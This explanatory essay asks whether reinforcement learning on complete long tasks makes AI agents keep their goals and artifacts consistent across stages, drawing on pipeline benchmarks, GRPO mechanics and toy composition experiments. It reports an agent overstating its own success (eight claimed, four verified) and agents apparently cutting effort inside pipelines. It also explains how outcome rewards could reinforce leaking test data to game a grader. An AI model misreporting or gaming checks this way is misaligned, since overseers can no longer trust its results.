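# Does reinforcement learning on whole long tasks teach AI agents to stay coherent from stage to stage?

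## What cross-stage coherence is, and two ways to train for it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read and write files, and respond to the results, over minutes or days. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an update makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Agents can now do many of the separate steps of a long project, but they still fail projects because a later step contradicts, loses or misuses what an earlier one produced. One proposed remedy is to train them on complete projects and reward only the end result. It is not yet clear whether that works better than training on the steps one at a time.

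In a small machine learning project, an agent might have to find out whether a new way of altering training photographs helps a classifier recognise rare birds. It writes down the hypothesis that accuracy will rise on the twenty rarest species. It splits the photographs into a training set and a test set and saves a list of which photographs are in each. Then it trains the classifier, analyses the predictions and writes a report.

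A project can fail even when every stage looks fine. The analysis script, written hours after the split, reshuffles the photographs instead of using the saved list, so some of the "test" pictures are ones the classifier has already trained on. The report gives average accuracy over all species, which went up, but not accuracy on the rare ones. Its main table comes from a results file left over from an earlier, buggy training run. A reviewer who saw only the report would probably find it competent.

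Cross-stage coherence means keeping the goal and the artifacts that serve it consistent from the first stage of a task to the last. An artifact is anything one stage leaves for later stages to use, such as the saved list, the results file or the written hypothesis. The agent may redo the split or drop the hypothesis, provided that it updates everything downstream to match. Coherence is different from skill at a single stage, which can be measured by giving the agent correct inputs and grading its output. Grades for isolated stages miss coherence because it depends on how the stages connect. An agent that trains a poor classifier, tests it on the right pictures and faithfully reports the disappointing result is coherent but not very skilled.

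Breaks like those in the bird project also occur in practice. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine learning paper with a chain of AI agents, and three of the attempts failed. The coding agent invented its own training settings instead of using those in the plan, called its own earlier functions with the wrong arguments, and calculated metrics inconsistently. At the writing stage, the agent worked from recent files without consulting the original idea and hypotheses, and the draft "read like a list of experiments". Four case studies are enough to show that such breaks happen, but too few to estimate how often.

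Many projects fail for reasons other than incoherence, since an agent can consistently pursue a bad idea. In the two projects of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents debugged code, managed their processors and ran heavy experiments without help. They failed partly because they could not judge which feedback mattered, and because they made small adjustments when the evidence favored a new approach.

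### The same stages, alone and in a pipeline

Giving an agent each stage separately and then the whole sequence can show whether something goes wrong between stages. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues did this in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), using a seven-stage analysis that starts from videos of fruit flies and ends with a statistical test of whether activating certain neurons changes how the flies walk. The stages include tracking the flies' bodies, converting their paths to common coordinates (registration), locating 21 body points on each fly (keypoint tracking) and classifying when a fly is walking. Claude Code running Opus 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.4 each attempted the full pipeline three times, receiving the raw data and all the stage instructions at once.

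The scores below are means over those attempts, with 1.0 as the passing mark.

| Stage | Claude Code, alone | Claude Code, in pipeline | Codex, alone | Codex, in pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | 1.93 | 1.92 | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| Keypoint tracking | 1.38 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 0.25 |
| Walking classifier | 2.28 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| Statistical comparison | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.30 |

A full pass was stricter than a mean of 1.0, since it required at least 95% of the test experiments to meet the threshold. On registration, Claude Code's score, an average of several criteria, hardly changed inside the pipeline, but its full passes fell from two in three tries to none. Across registration, keypoint tracking and the walking classifier, the two agents had five full passes in eighteen tries inside the pipeline. Neither agent passed the final statistical comparison there, although Claude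 Code had solved it as a standalone task.

The graders scored registration, keypoint tracking and walking classification independently of upstream outputs, so errors in earlier stages cannot explain the drop on these three. For example, they ran the walking classifier on held-out labelled data, so a bad body tracker could not lower its score. The difference was that each stage was now part of a larger job. Nearly half of the keypoint and walking-classifier model files from the pipeline runs broke the interface that the prompt specified, and the graders could not evaluate them, although the agents had the same specification when they did the stages alone. The agents also took simpler approaches in the pipeline runs. Claude Code trained its keypoint networks for fewer passes over the data, and Codex left out the data augmentation it had used every time it did the stage alone.

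A broken interface fits the definition of incoherence because, by the end of the task, the agent is no longer following an instruction from the start. Shorter training looks more like the agent limiting its effort. The pipeline scores combine both problems, so not all of the drop should be attributed to a loss of coherence.

Horstmann and colleagues then replaced the agents' fly tracks with correct ones, because no agent had passed body tracking even as a separate task. Both agents still failed the final comparison every time, with scores of 0.53 for Claude Code and 0.33 for Codex. When the researchers supplied correct outputs from every upstream stage, the scores rose to 0.93 and 0.83, with Claude Code passing two of three attempts and Codex one of three. Codex had scored about the same on the final stage alone, so upstream errors seem to account for its failure. Claude Code stayed slightly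 below its separate score, which suggests that its work on the final stage had also got worse. These results come from one pipeline, three attempts per setting and models that their developers have since replaced.

A newer comparison supports the same conclusion. In *ResearchFlow-Eval*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out a machine learning project from literature review to finished paper, based on a published method for decoding movement from brain recordings. Each stage started either from the agent's own earlier work or from material derived from the published paper. Starting from the paper's material raised the overall score by 21.3 points out of 100 for Codex with GPT-5.5, 16.7 for Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and 12.2 for Kimi Code with K3. The gain in experimental execution came mostly from better results and better-supported claims, and less from whether the code ran.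 But the published paper's plan is probably better than the agent's own, so part of the gain reflects the quality of the inputs. The agents' accounts of their own work give a more direct sign of incoherence. In its first run, GPT-6 Astra reported success on eight of ten required claims, but the judge found that only four met their criteria.

### One training loop, two kinds of task

Reinforcement learning could address these failures in two ways that use the same underlying methods. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes these methods in general terms, including the group-relative method GRPO.

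The loop begins with rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task. The model makes several at the same task, say eight, and the software records each one as a trajectory of observations and actions. A grader then assigns each attempt a reward. An outcome reward depends only on the final result. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, write it as

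$$R(q,\tau) = g(\hat{y}(\tau),\, y_q^*)$$

where $q$ is the task, $\tau$ the trajectory, $\hat{y}(\tau)$ the final answer it produced, $y_q^*$ the reference answer and $g$ the rule that compares them. A step reward, by contrast, pays for progress along the way.

Next the algorithm compares the attempts with one another. For attempt $i$ in a group of $G$, the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}$$

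If two of the eight attempts succeed with reward 1 and six fail with reward 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the actions in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. A cap limits how much any single change in probability can add to the training objective. When all eight attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, which often happens on tasks the model almost never completes.

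With a pure outcome reward, every action in an attempt gets the same advantage. If an attempt includes a pointless detour but still produces a good report, the update reinforces the detour too. Training has to average out this noise over many attempts. Credit assignment, or working out which actions contributed to the outcome, gets harder as attempts grow longer. Zhang and colleagues considered it largely unsolved for long, interdependent sequences of tool calls.

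Subtask training applies the loop to one stage at a time. For the bird project, the developers would build one exercise that rewards a clean split of the photographs, another that supplies a correct split and rewards an accurate classifier, and a third that supplies a correct results file and rewards a clear report. These exercises are short and give quick feedback. But the agent writing the report never encounters two results files, one of them stale, because the developers have tidied the folder. The agent also isn't penalized for reshuffling the split if the exercise ends before anyone uses it.

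In whole-task training, one attempt runs from hypothesis to report, and the reward depends on the end result. Suppose the grader reruns the winning classifier on the saved test list and compares the accuracy with the report's table. An attempt that copied the stale file scores below one that copied the right file, and the update reinforces whatever the better attempt did differently, which may include checking the file's date before copying. In their survey, Li and colleagues make a related argument against methods that learn from labelled preferences at each stage. Such methods can rank two search queries by how good they look at that moment, but they cannot trace a bad final answer back to the query. The survey also found it impractical, as of 2025, to train a full hierarchy of planning and executing agents end to end, so most groups trained only the planner.

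A weakness of whole-task training is that it rewards only what the grader checks. Reshuffling the bird photographs puts training pictures into the test set and raises measured accuracy. If the grader checks only that accuracy, whole-task training will reinforce the reshuffling. Subtask training might also produce coherence across stages, because an agent that learns in each separate exercise to read the configuration file before writing any code might keep the habit in a long project, even if it never trained on one.

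### Why step accuracy is a poor guide

People often use a simple formula in place of an explanation of why long tasks fail. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability $p$ regardless of what came before, and that one failed step makes the whole task fail. A task of $T$ steps then succeeds with probability $p^T$. With $p = 0.99$, a thirty-step task succeeds about 74% of the time and a hundred-step task about 37%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same idea to time. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, doubling a task's length squares its success probability. The essay offers the constant rate as a baseline from which to measure departures.

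Under this formula, raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.995 raises success on a hundred-step task from 37% to 61%. Tests of whole-task training could therefore show a large gain on long projects even if the model got only slightly better at every step and no more coherent.

It can also seem to fit when its assumptions are false. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) describes a benchmark of complete research tasks on which published agents finished up to about 70% of the steps on average but only 0 to 3% of the tasks. Ten independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, would all succeed about 3% of the time, which is close to the observed rate. But the steps in these tasks depend on one another. If a required model fails to load, that single error may be counted several times, as a zero for the evaluation, the statistical comparison and the ablation study (which removes parts of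 a method to see what each contributes).

Errors that cluster in this way make success on the whole task more likely than the average success rate per step would predict. Suppose half of all attempts succeed at every step, and the other half have an 80% chance of success at each step. The average success rate per step is 90%, so the formula gives 35% for ten steps. The true figure is 55%, because all the failures fall in the same half of the attempts.

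Coding agents show strong dependence of this kind. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked ten agents to build a software feature in stages, each building on the agent's own earlier code, without telling them whether a stage had passed its tests. The new behaviour requested at a stage worked 70.2% of the time if the previous stage had passed and 22.6% if it had failed. Differences in agent ability and task difficulty could explain some of that gap, but it appeared for every agent, and most of it remained in comparisons within the same task and stage (72.6% against 29.0%). When every earlier stage had passed, later stages showed no downward trend, so the state of the inherited code mattered far more than the number of stages behind it.

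*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the product rule directly on chains of requests to web services. Success on chains of 20 subtasks was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the separate subtask rates. Some of that surplus comes from the chains' design. Links between subtasks were sparse, and successful runs on the longest chains typically needed only 14 calls, so the nominal length of 20 overstates the number of steps that could go wrong. Excluding unsolved cases, 77% of the failed runs had put the system into the correct final state but failed at the last handover, delivering the wrong answer.

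Counting steps is also awkward because some steps may matter much more than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that only about 5 to 10% of the tokens (word fragments) a language model produces depend on distant context, so reliability depends on a few decisions. In the bird project, those would be the choice of split, metric and results file rather than the hundreds of lines of plotting code. The mix of errors may also change with task length. In more than 3,100 trajectories from four domains, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) found that planning and memory failures came to dominate as tasks grew longer, which a single fixed $p$ cannot represent.

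The formula also leaves out repair. An agent that notices the reshuffled split and reruns the analysis loses ten minutes but saves the project. This seems rare at present. In the *FeatureArc* runs, agents overlooked the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, though they fixed it in 34 of the 50 stages where they noticed it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, they found that evidence against the fatal error was present before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A sample of failures cannot show how often repair succeeds, but this one suggests that agents often had information they could have used. Whole-task training could plausibly teach agents to check their own earlier work, since exercises with tidy inputs give them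 no occasion to do so.

### What evidence would answer the question

A fair test starts with two copies of the same base model. One trains on isolated stages and the other on whole projects, using the same underlying material and the same number of training tokens. Matching the number of attempts instead could give the whole-project copy about five times the practice, since one attempt at the whole bird project might use as many tokens as five stage exercises. Both copies also need the same harness, the software that supplies tools and manages context. Trehan and Chopra, for example, put a configuration file into every prompt to try to stop their agent from reinventing its settings. Giving only one copy that kind of help would make the comparison unfair. The test is easiest to set up with toy tasks, such as training one copy on single operations on a data structure and the other on long sequences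 of them.

Both copies then attempt whole projects that neither has seen. Final success is necessary evidence but not sufficient, because the exponent in $p^T$ means that a small gain in ordinary skill at each stage can also raise final success a lot. The experimenters should therefore also test both copies on isolated stages, to see how much of any lead is ordinary skill, and measure consistency directly. For the bird project, that means comparing the photographs used in the analysis with the saved list, tracing each number in the table to the run that produced it, and checking that the conclusion is about the rare species. Testing only the last stage would miss many failures. Of 273 *FeatureArc* runs that passed the final stage's tests, 69 failed when the testers checked the whole feature.

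The most persuasive result would be that the two copies perform equally well on separate stages, but the one trained on whole tasks is more consistent and more successful on complete projects. If that copy succeeded more often without being more consistent, it would more likely have become better at individual steps or learned to satisfy the grader in some other way.

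## Data structures: training on single operations or on whole sequences

The closest experiment to this test so far uses toy tasks. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained some copies of a language model on single operations, such as adding a number to a list, and others on sequences of operations, then tested every copy on both. The copies trained on sequences improved at sequences and did about as well on single operations as the copies trained only on those. Training on single operations often improved performance on them but helped little with sequences.

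### Tasks as graphs

A binary search tree stores numbers so that everything to the left of a number is smaller and everything to the right is larger. Suppose a model starts with an empty tree and must insert 5, 2 and 8, then delete 2, then insert 3. The 5 goes at the top, with 2 to its left and 8 to its right. After the deletion, 3 takes the empty place to the left of 5. A model that overlooks the deletion will put 3 below 2 and return the wrong tree, even though it performs the last insertion correctly on the tree it has. The stale results file in the bird project is a larger example of the same problem.

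He and colleagues describe such a task as a dependency graph. Each node is one use of a skill, such as inserting 8, and an arrow joins two nodes when one needs the other's output. The input $x_v$ and output $z_v$ of a node $v$ are

$$x_v=\psi_v\big(\ell_v,(z_u)_{u\in\mathrm{pred}(v)}\big),\qquad z_v=f_{\kappa(v)}(x_v)$$

where $\ell_v$ is the local instruction ("insert 8"), the $z_u$ are the outputs of the nodes with arrows into $v$, $\psi_v$ combines these into an input, and $f_{\kappa(v)}$ is the function that the skill computes. The last node's output is the answer. For the search tree the graph is a line of five nodes, and each node receives the tree as the previous one left it.

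The researchers distinguish three levels of difficulty by the shape of this graph. Level I repeats one skill along a line, such as ten insertions in a row, so the only added difficulty is length. Level II mixes insertions and deletions along the line, so the model has to pass results from one skill to another. At Level III the graph branches and merges, so a step may need a result the model worked out much earlier.

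The Level III task is to build a segment tree, which splits an array in half repeatedly until it reaches single elements and then merges summaries of the pieces back together. Each summary includes the largest sum of any run of neighbouring elements. In the array [2, −1, 3, 1], the best run in the left half sums to 2 and the best in the right half to 4, but the best run overall crosses the middle and sums to 5. To find it, the model has to combine the best run that touches the right edge of the left half with the best run that touches the left edge of the right half. The model works through the whole right half between finishing the left half and merging the two.

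### What each kind of training taught

Most experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. The researchers repeated the Level II comparison with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Level I and II tasks covered five structures: arrays, binary search trees, heaps, hashmaps and counting Bloom filters, which represent a set as a row of counters. The model read the starting contents and the instructions as text, then wrote out its reasoning and the final contents in a single response. A program compared the final contents with the correct answer and gave a reward of 1 if they matched and 0 otherwise.

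Both kinds of training used GRPO with the same settings. Each ran for 30 updates, and each update used 128 problems with five attempts per problem. Training problems had lengths from 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths up to 30. Length means the number of items in the structure and, for a sequence, also the number of operations.

At Level I, both kinds of training made the model better at single insertions. But the model trained on single operations improved only marginally on sequences of insertions, while the model trained on whole sequences improved on those too. As problems got longer, every model's performance fell far more on sequences than on single operations.

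The gap widened at Level II. For all three base models, training on single insertions and deletions gave little or no improvement on mixed sequences, while training on mixed sequences clearly helped. He and colleagues also counted how often a sequence switched between inserting and deleting. Since 70% of the operations were insertions, a ten-operation training sequence would switch about four times on average. As the number of switches rose, the model trained on single operations continued to perform much like the untrained one, so practicing the two skills separately seems to have taught it almost nothing about switching between them.

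At Level III, all the models scored near the maximum on the separate skills. On whole segment trees, the operation-trained model did hardly better than the untrained one, and its accuracy soon fell to almost zero as the arrays grew. The sequence-trained model did much better, though its accuracy also fell sharply.

He and colleagues conclude that coordinating distant results is a harder obstacle than length or switching alone. But segment trees also take many more steps. If length means the number of elements in the array, a tree over $n$ elements needs two skill uses for each of its $n$ leaves and three for each of the $n-1$ nodes above them, or $5n-3$ in total. An array of 30 therefore takes 147 skill uses, while a Level II sequence of the same nominal length takes 30 operations. Some of the extra difficulty at Level III must come from the number of steps.

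The ceiling also complicates this comparison. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that a model trained with GRPO learns as little from prompts that are too easy as from prompts that are too hard. If a model gets 98% of its attempts right, about 90% of its groups of five will be all correct, and it will learn nothing from them. The operation-trained model may therefore have changed very little in training at Level III. Its failure on whole trees still shows that more practice on mastered operations is a poor use of training time, but it doesn't show how a model would perform if it had learned as much from single operations as the other model learned from whole trees. Level I is better evidence on that point because the model had room to improve on single insertions and did.

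Training on whole sequences wasn't enough by itself. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitated solutions that a program generated from handwritten templates. These solutions spelled out the state of the structure after every operation. The imitating model did well at the lengths it had trained on but dropped off steeply on longer problems, where the model trained by reinforcement learning held up better. The training method wasn't the only difference between the two runs. The imitation run used 300 updates on batches of 32 examples and a different learning rate. The templates also imposed one rigid way of writing a solution, whereas reinforcement learning let the model keep any checking habits it already had.

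Training on sequences helped the model with new versions of the same task, but less with tasks that needed something new. The trained model stayed ahead of the untrained one when the researchers made search trees more lopsided or changed how densely a graph's points were connected. It gained only modestly when it had to split points along two dimensions or recognise a search-tree problem in a story about patients booking appointments. Training directly on the two-dimensional tasks brought much larger gains. If the same holds for research agents, training on whole bird-classification projects would help with longer bird projects, but less with projects that need unfamiliar methods.

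A small pilot repeated the comparison for tool use with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a model turns a user's request into function calls. One copy of Qwen3-4B was trained on 300 requests that each needed one call, and another on 300 that each needed several. Both were tested on 100 requests that needed one call and 200 that needed several. Again, the copy trained on single calls did poorly on requests that needed several, while the other copy did well on both kinds.

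This is weaker evidence about coherence than the toy tasks are, although it looks like a step towards real agents. A typical request that needs several calls is for the weather in several cities. No call uses another call's output, so the dependency graph would have no arrows between them. The copy trained on single calls may simply have learned to write one call and stop, since that was right in every training example.

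### Why success on single operations guarantees so little

He and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's error rate on single operations, measured over the mix of cases in its training data, and let $T$ be the number of operations in a sequence. Then

$$\Pr[\text{failure}]\le C_T\,\varepsilon,\qquad C_T=\sup_c\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(c)}{q(c)}$$

Here $c$ is a case, meaning an operation together with its input. Its share of the training data is $q(c)$, and $\mu_t(c)$ is the probability that a model with no mistakes so far meets it at step $t$. Summing $\mu_t(c)$ over the steps gives the average number of times the case comes up in a sequence. $C_T$ is the largest ratio of that number to $q(c)$ across all cases.

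The bound follows from the fact that a failed sequence must contain a first mistake. The chance of failure is therefore at most the sum, over all steps, of the chance of making a mistake at that step after getting every earlier step right. Each of these chances is an average over the cases the model may meet at that step. Rewriting these averages in terms of how often the cases appear in training shows that the sum is at most $C_T\varepsilon$.

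The factor $C_T$ is always at least $T$. Each of the $T$ operations in a sequence falls under one case, so the counts in the numerators add up to $T$, while the training shares in the denominators add up to 1. At least one case must therefore have a ratio of $T$ or more. $C_T$ equals $T$ when the training data contain every case in exactly the same proportion as the sequences do.

With an error rate of 1% and 30 operations, the bound on the failure rate is 30% in this best case. Independent errors would give a failure rate of 26%, by the $p^T$ formula. The bound is higher because it also covers the worst possible arrangement of errors. For example, suppose a model must insert the numbers 1 to 30 into a list in order, and gets only the last insertion wrong, every time. Its error rate is one in 30, or 3.3%, but it fails every sequence, and the bound is also 100%.

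The guarantee is much weaker when the exercises underrepresent operations that are common in real sequences. Suppose that deleting a number with branches on both sides makes up 1% of the single-operation exercises but 10% of the steps in real sequences. It would come up three times on average in a sequence of 30, so $C_T$ would be at least 300, and a 1% error rate on the exercises would guarantee nothing about whole sequences. A model that always failed at this deletion and never at anything else would score 99% on the exercises but fail almost every long sequence.

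Such gaps are more likely at Level II, because a deletion may act on a structure that a series of insertions has just produced, and separate exercises may rarely include structures like it. At Level III, the model also has to choose which branch to work on when two are ready. An exercise with a single operation never includes that choice, so even perfect scores on the exercises don't limit the failure rate.

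The argument assumes that a model is as reliable at an operation inside a long task as it is at the same operation alone. For this reason, He and colleagues call the resulting guarantee optimistic. The assumption did not hold on the fruit-fly pipeline of Horstmann and colleagues, where agents did worse at the same stages when those were part of a longer job.

A high upper limit also doesn't imply that an operation-trained model will fail on long sequences, only that it could. The mathematics doesn't show which kind of training produces the lower error rate, so the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

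In the opposite direction the guarantee is much tighter. If every sequence starts with a single operation, and a mistake there always ruins the final answer, then the model can't get the first operation wrong more often than it fails whole sequences. A model that fails 10% of sequences makes a first-step mistake in at most 10% of them, however long they are. For a separate test of single operations the bound becomes

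$$\varepsilon\le C_1\,\Pr[\text{failure}]$$

where $C_1$ compares the cases in that test with the cases that begin sequences, and equals 1 if the two match.

The assumption that a first mistake makes the final answer wrong is doubtful even for lists. If the first operation inserts 40 at the front and a later one deletes the front item, a model that wrote 41 by mistake can still return the right list. A model can also notice an error and correct it. He and colleagues found that making the model print intermediate states in a fixed format lowered its accuracy, and they suggest that the format may have interrupted its self-correction. With repair, a model could in principle get every first operation wrong, fix it later, and score perfectly on sequences while failing the single-operation test. Single-operation error rates still set an upper limit on the sequence failure rate, since repair can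 only lower it, but the sequence failure rate no longer sets an upper limit on single-operation error rates.

The reverse bound assumes that an agent never notices and repairs an earlier mistake, which is one of the main things whole-task training might teach it. This limits how well the theory applies to long projects, but it doesn't undermine the observed result that training on sequences also taught single operations. That result is hardly surprising, since every sequence is made of single operations.

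### What else could explain the gap

Both kinds of training had the same number of updates and attempts, but the sequence-trained model practised more operations in each attempt. Thirty updates on 128 problems with five attempts each come to 19,200 attempts. If sequence lengths were evenly spread from 5 to 10 operations, the sequence-trained model carried out about 144,000 operations in those attempts, compared with 19,200 for the operation-trained model. He and colleagues don't report matching the two for tokens or computing time. The sequence-trained model's advantage might shrink if the operation-trained model had several times as many updates, though more updates would help little where its score was already near the maximum.

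The sequence-trained model also practised on bigger structures. A list of ten items grows to about 14 over ten operations when 70% of them are insertions, while the single-operation exercises started with at most ten items. Size probably isn't the main cause, because the single-operation tests included structures of up to 30 items, and accuracy on those fell much less than accuracy on sequences. A better check would be to train a third copy on single operations taken from the middle of real sequences. That copy would see every case as often as it occurs in sequences, but would never carry a result forward. If it matched the sequence-trained model on long sequences, the benefit of sequence training would come from seeing those cases. If it still lagged behind, carrying results forward would look like a separate skill.

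Also, no copy trained on operations first and sequences afterwards, which is how a developer would probably combine the two. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that order effective in a different setting. Researchers disagree about whether a model must see skills combined before reinforcement learning starts.

At Level II, models from the two kinds of training performed comparably on single operations but very differently on sequences, which by one standard is close to what a persuasive test of whole-task training should show. But the $p^T$ formula implies that a difference in accuracy too small to notice on a test of single operations could still produce a wide gap over thirty steps.

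Scoring the intermediate states would help settle this by showing whether the operation-trained model makes slips at a steady rate, applies an operation to an out-of-date copy of the list, or loses its place in the instructions. He and colleagues scored only the final answers because asking for intermediate ones lowers accuracy. One plausible guess is that sequence training taught the model to write out the full contents after each operation and work from the latest version, which would be a small-scale form of coherence.

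Even so, tracking a list through a single response is much easier than what agents have to do. The instructions specify every operation and remain in context throughout. The model keeps no files that another process might overwrite, and it never has to decide whether an old result is still valid. If training on parts fails to teach even this bookkeeping, it seems unlikely to teach the harder kind by itself. Success after training on sequences is a weaker reason for optimism about whole projects.

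### Components trained one at a time or together

Systems of several cooperating models allow a related comparison in a more practical setting. *Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a system that answers questions about conversations too long for a model to read at once. One agent extracts important facts, a second condenses them into a user profile, and a third retrieves what it needs and answers a multiple-choice question. The facts and the profile are artifacts in the sense used here, and the later agents cannot recover a fact that the first agent drops.

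The researchers trained the agents either one at a time, with the other two frozen, or all at once. They tried both approaches with one shared model playing every role and with a separate model for each role. They also varied the reward, which could include one part for the agent's own job, measured for example by the share of relevant facts it extracted, and another for the final answer. In the full method, an agent got more of the reward for the final answer if its own scores tended to rise and fall with the system's.

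The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, for conversation histories of three lengths in tokens.

| Training | 32,000 | 128,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, untrained | 51 | 48 | 45 |
| Shared model, one role at a time | 57 | 56 | 54 |
| Shared model, all roles together | 60 | 59 | 59 |
| Separate models, untrained | 50 | 46 | 44 |
| Separate models, one at a time | 57 | 61 | 59 |
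| Separate models, together, full method | 64 | 70 | 66 |
| Separate models, together, both rewards unweighted | 62 | 65 | 63 |
| Separate models, together, own-job reward only | 57 | 65 | 61 |
| Separate models, together, final-answer reward only | 60 | 64 | 60 |

Agents trained together scored higher than agents trained one at a time in every comparison, by 3 to 5 points with a shared model and by 7 to 9 with separate models. Part of the larger gap comes from how the full method divides credit. The gap for separate models is 4 or 5 points when both rewards are unweighted, which is closer to what the agents trained one at a time received. The tests had only 100 questions for the shortest histories and 200 for each of the others, so the choice of questions alone gives a single score near 60% a standard error of about 5 points for the shortest histories and 3.5 for the others. Averaging over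 several runs doesn't remove that error, but the error matters less for differences between systems that answered the same questions.

The amount of training doesn't obviously explain the gap. On the 128,000-token histories, training the agents one after another took 790 steps in total, while training them together took 350, with similar compute per step. However, each agent got somewhat more updates of its own when they trained together.

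This comparison also differs from one between subtask and whole-task training, because agents trained one at a time still ran in the full pipeline and earned a reward for the final answer. They just couldn't adapt while their partners were changing too.

The rows that test each reward alone are more relevant to the question. Agents rewarded only for their own jobs did about as well as agents rewarded only for the final answer. They scored 3 points lower on the shortest histories and 1 point higher on the other two lengths. Well-designed step rewards may therefore be a reasonable substitute for an outcome reward. However, these step rewards were unusually informative, because the extraction agent's score depended on keeping the facts that the later question would need. In a research project, developers rarely know in advance which details a later stage will need.

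*Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger effect on a path-planning task. Two agents trained separately solved 11.0% and 14.5% of the problems alone and 16.0% when paired. Agents trained together solved 96.0%. But the joint training also scored each agent's contribution at every turn and continued each attempt from the best of four candidate actions. This is much richer feedback than a single reward at the end, so the result shows how much agents can gain from training together, but not whether an outcome reward alone would have been enough.

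Joint training doesn't always help. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three arrangements of cooperating agents on mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only the final answer. They compared each arrangement with a single model that was trained alone to solve the problems and then played every role. The single model did as well or better in two of the arrangements. In one, several agents answered independently and another agent combined their answers. In the other, one agent wrote a plan, several workers proposed solutions and a last agent wrote the final answer.

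Joint training outperformed solo training only when one agent wrote an answer, a second agent could return it for revision, and the two had separate trainable parameters. Even then, the advantage disappeared for the largest model on coding. The evaluator learned to return unfinished answers, and the writer learned to complete them on the next turn. Neither habit is very useful without the other, which may be why a model training alone never acquired them. However, much of the advantage came from the extra turns, and on mathematics, letting the larger solo models write longer answers closed most of the gap. Zeng and colleagues trained each setting once and didn't match tokens or computing time.

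The solo model in that study practised on complete problems, so its success doesn't support training on fragments. It does suggest that training on whole tasks is most likely to help when what the agent does in one part has to depend on what happened in another. Much of a research project is like that. If the analysis gives an odd result, the agent should go back and check the data split, and if a check fails, it should change the report.

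## Puzzles with known parts: whether reward creates the skill of combining them

The models that He and colleagues trained on whole sequences learned to handle sequences, but their experiment doesn't show where that skill came from. The reward may have created it, or the models may already have kept track of a list occasionally and the reward made them do so more often. If reward can create the skill of combining stages, developers of research agents can teach each stage separately and then reward finished projects. If reward only strengthens what a model already does, they must first get the model to produce some coherent projects, for example by training it to imitate good ones.

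Researchers often study this question with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100. On some benchmarks, the starting model (before reinforcement learning) catches up with its trained version as k grows. Some researchers conclude from this that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspected that such tests hid real learning because the starting models could already solve most of the problems, so they built a task that no model could have seen before.

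### Nested functions with meaningless names

The task uses 25 short functions that alter a string of letters. Each has a meaningless name, such as func_16, so a model can't guess what it does. One function removes adjacent repeats, and another adds a reversed copy of the string to its end. Applied to "abb" in that order, they give "ab" and then "abba". In the opposite order they give "abbbba" and then "aba". A model therefore has to apply the functions in the right order and pass the intermediate string from one to the next.

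The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the functions one at a time. They showed it each function's definition, kept its correct solutions, deleted the definitions and fine-tuned it on about 116,000 of the resulting examples. They never showed it the definitions again. They then trained three copies by reinforcement learning, one on single functions, one on pairs and one on an even mix, and rewarded only a correct final string. They trained a fourth copy on pairs by rejection fine-tuning, in which a model repeatedly generates solutions and learns to imitate the correct ones.

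All of this later practice used one group of functions, and the tests used the others. So, unlike in the data-structure experiments, extra practice with particular functions couldn't directly improve the test scores.

The copy trained on single functions solved about 90% of single-function problems, but under 25% of pairs and almost nothing longer. The copy trained on pairs solved 64% of new pairs and 27% of triples, which it had not been trained on. On four nested functions, training that included pairs raised accuracy from 1% to about 15%. The copy trained to imitate its own correct solutions to pairs solved only 15% of pairs and never more than 2.6% of triples.

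Practice on pairs of functions also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. Yuan and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort the answers to three-function problems by type of error. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting, for example by working out one function and stopping, and more than a third misread its structure. Practice on single functions hardly changed this. After practice on pairs, no answer ignored the nesting, and the most common error was getting an individual function wrong within the correct structure. This suggests that practice on single functions failed because the model wasn't combining them at all, not because small errors accumulated.

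On pairs of functions, the starting model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as the sceptics would predict, but on harder problems it fell further behind. With five nested functions, the copy trained on the mix led by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024.

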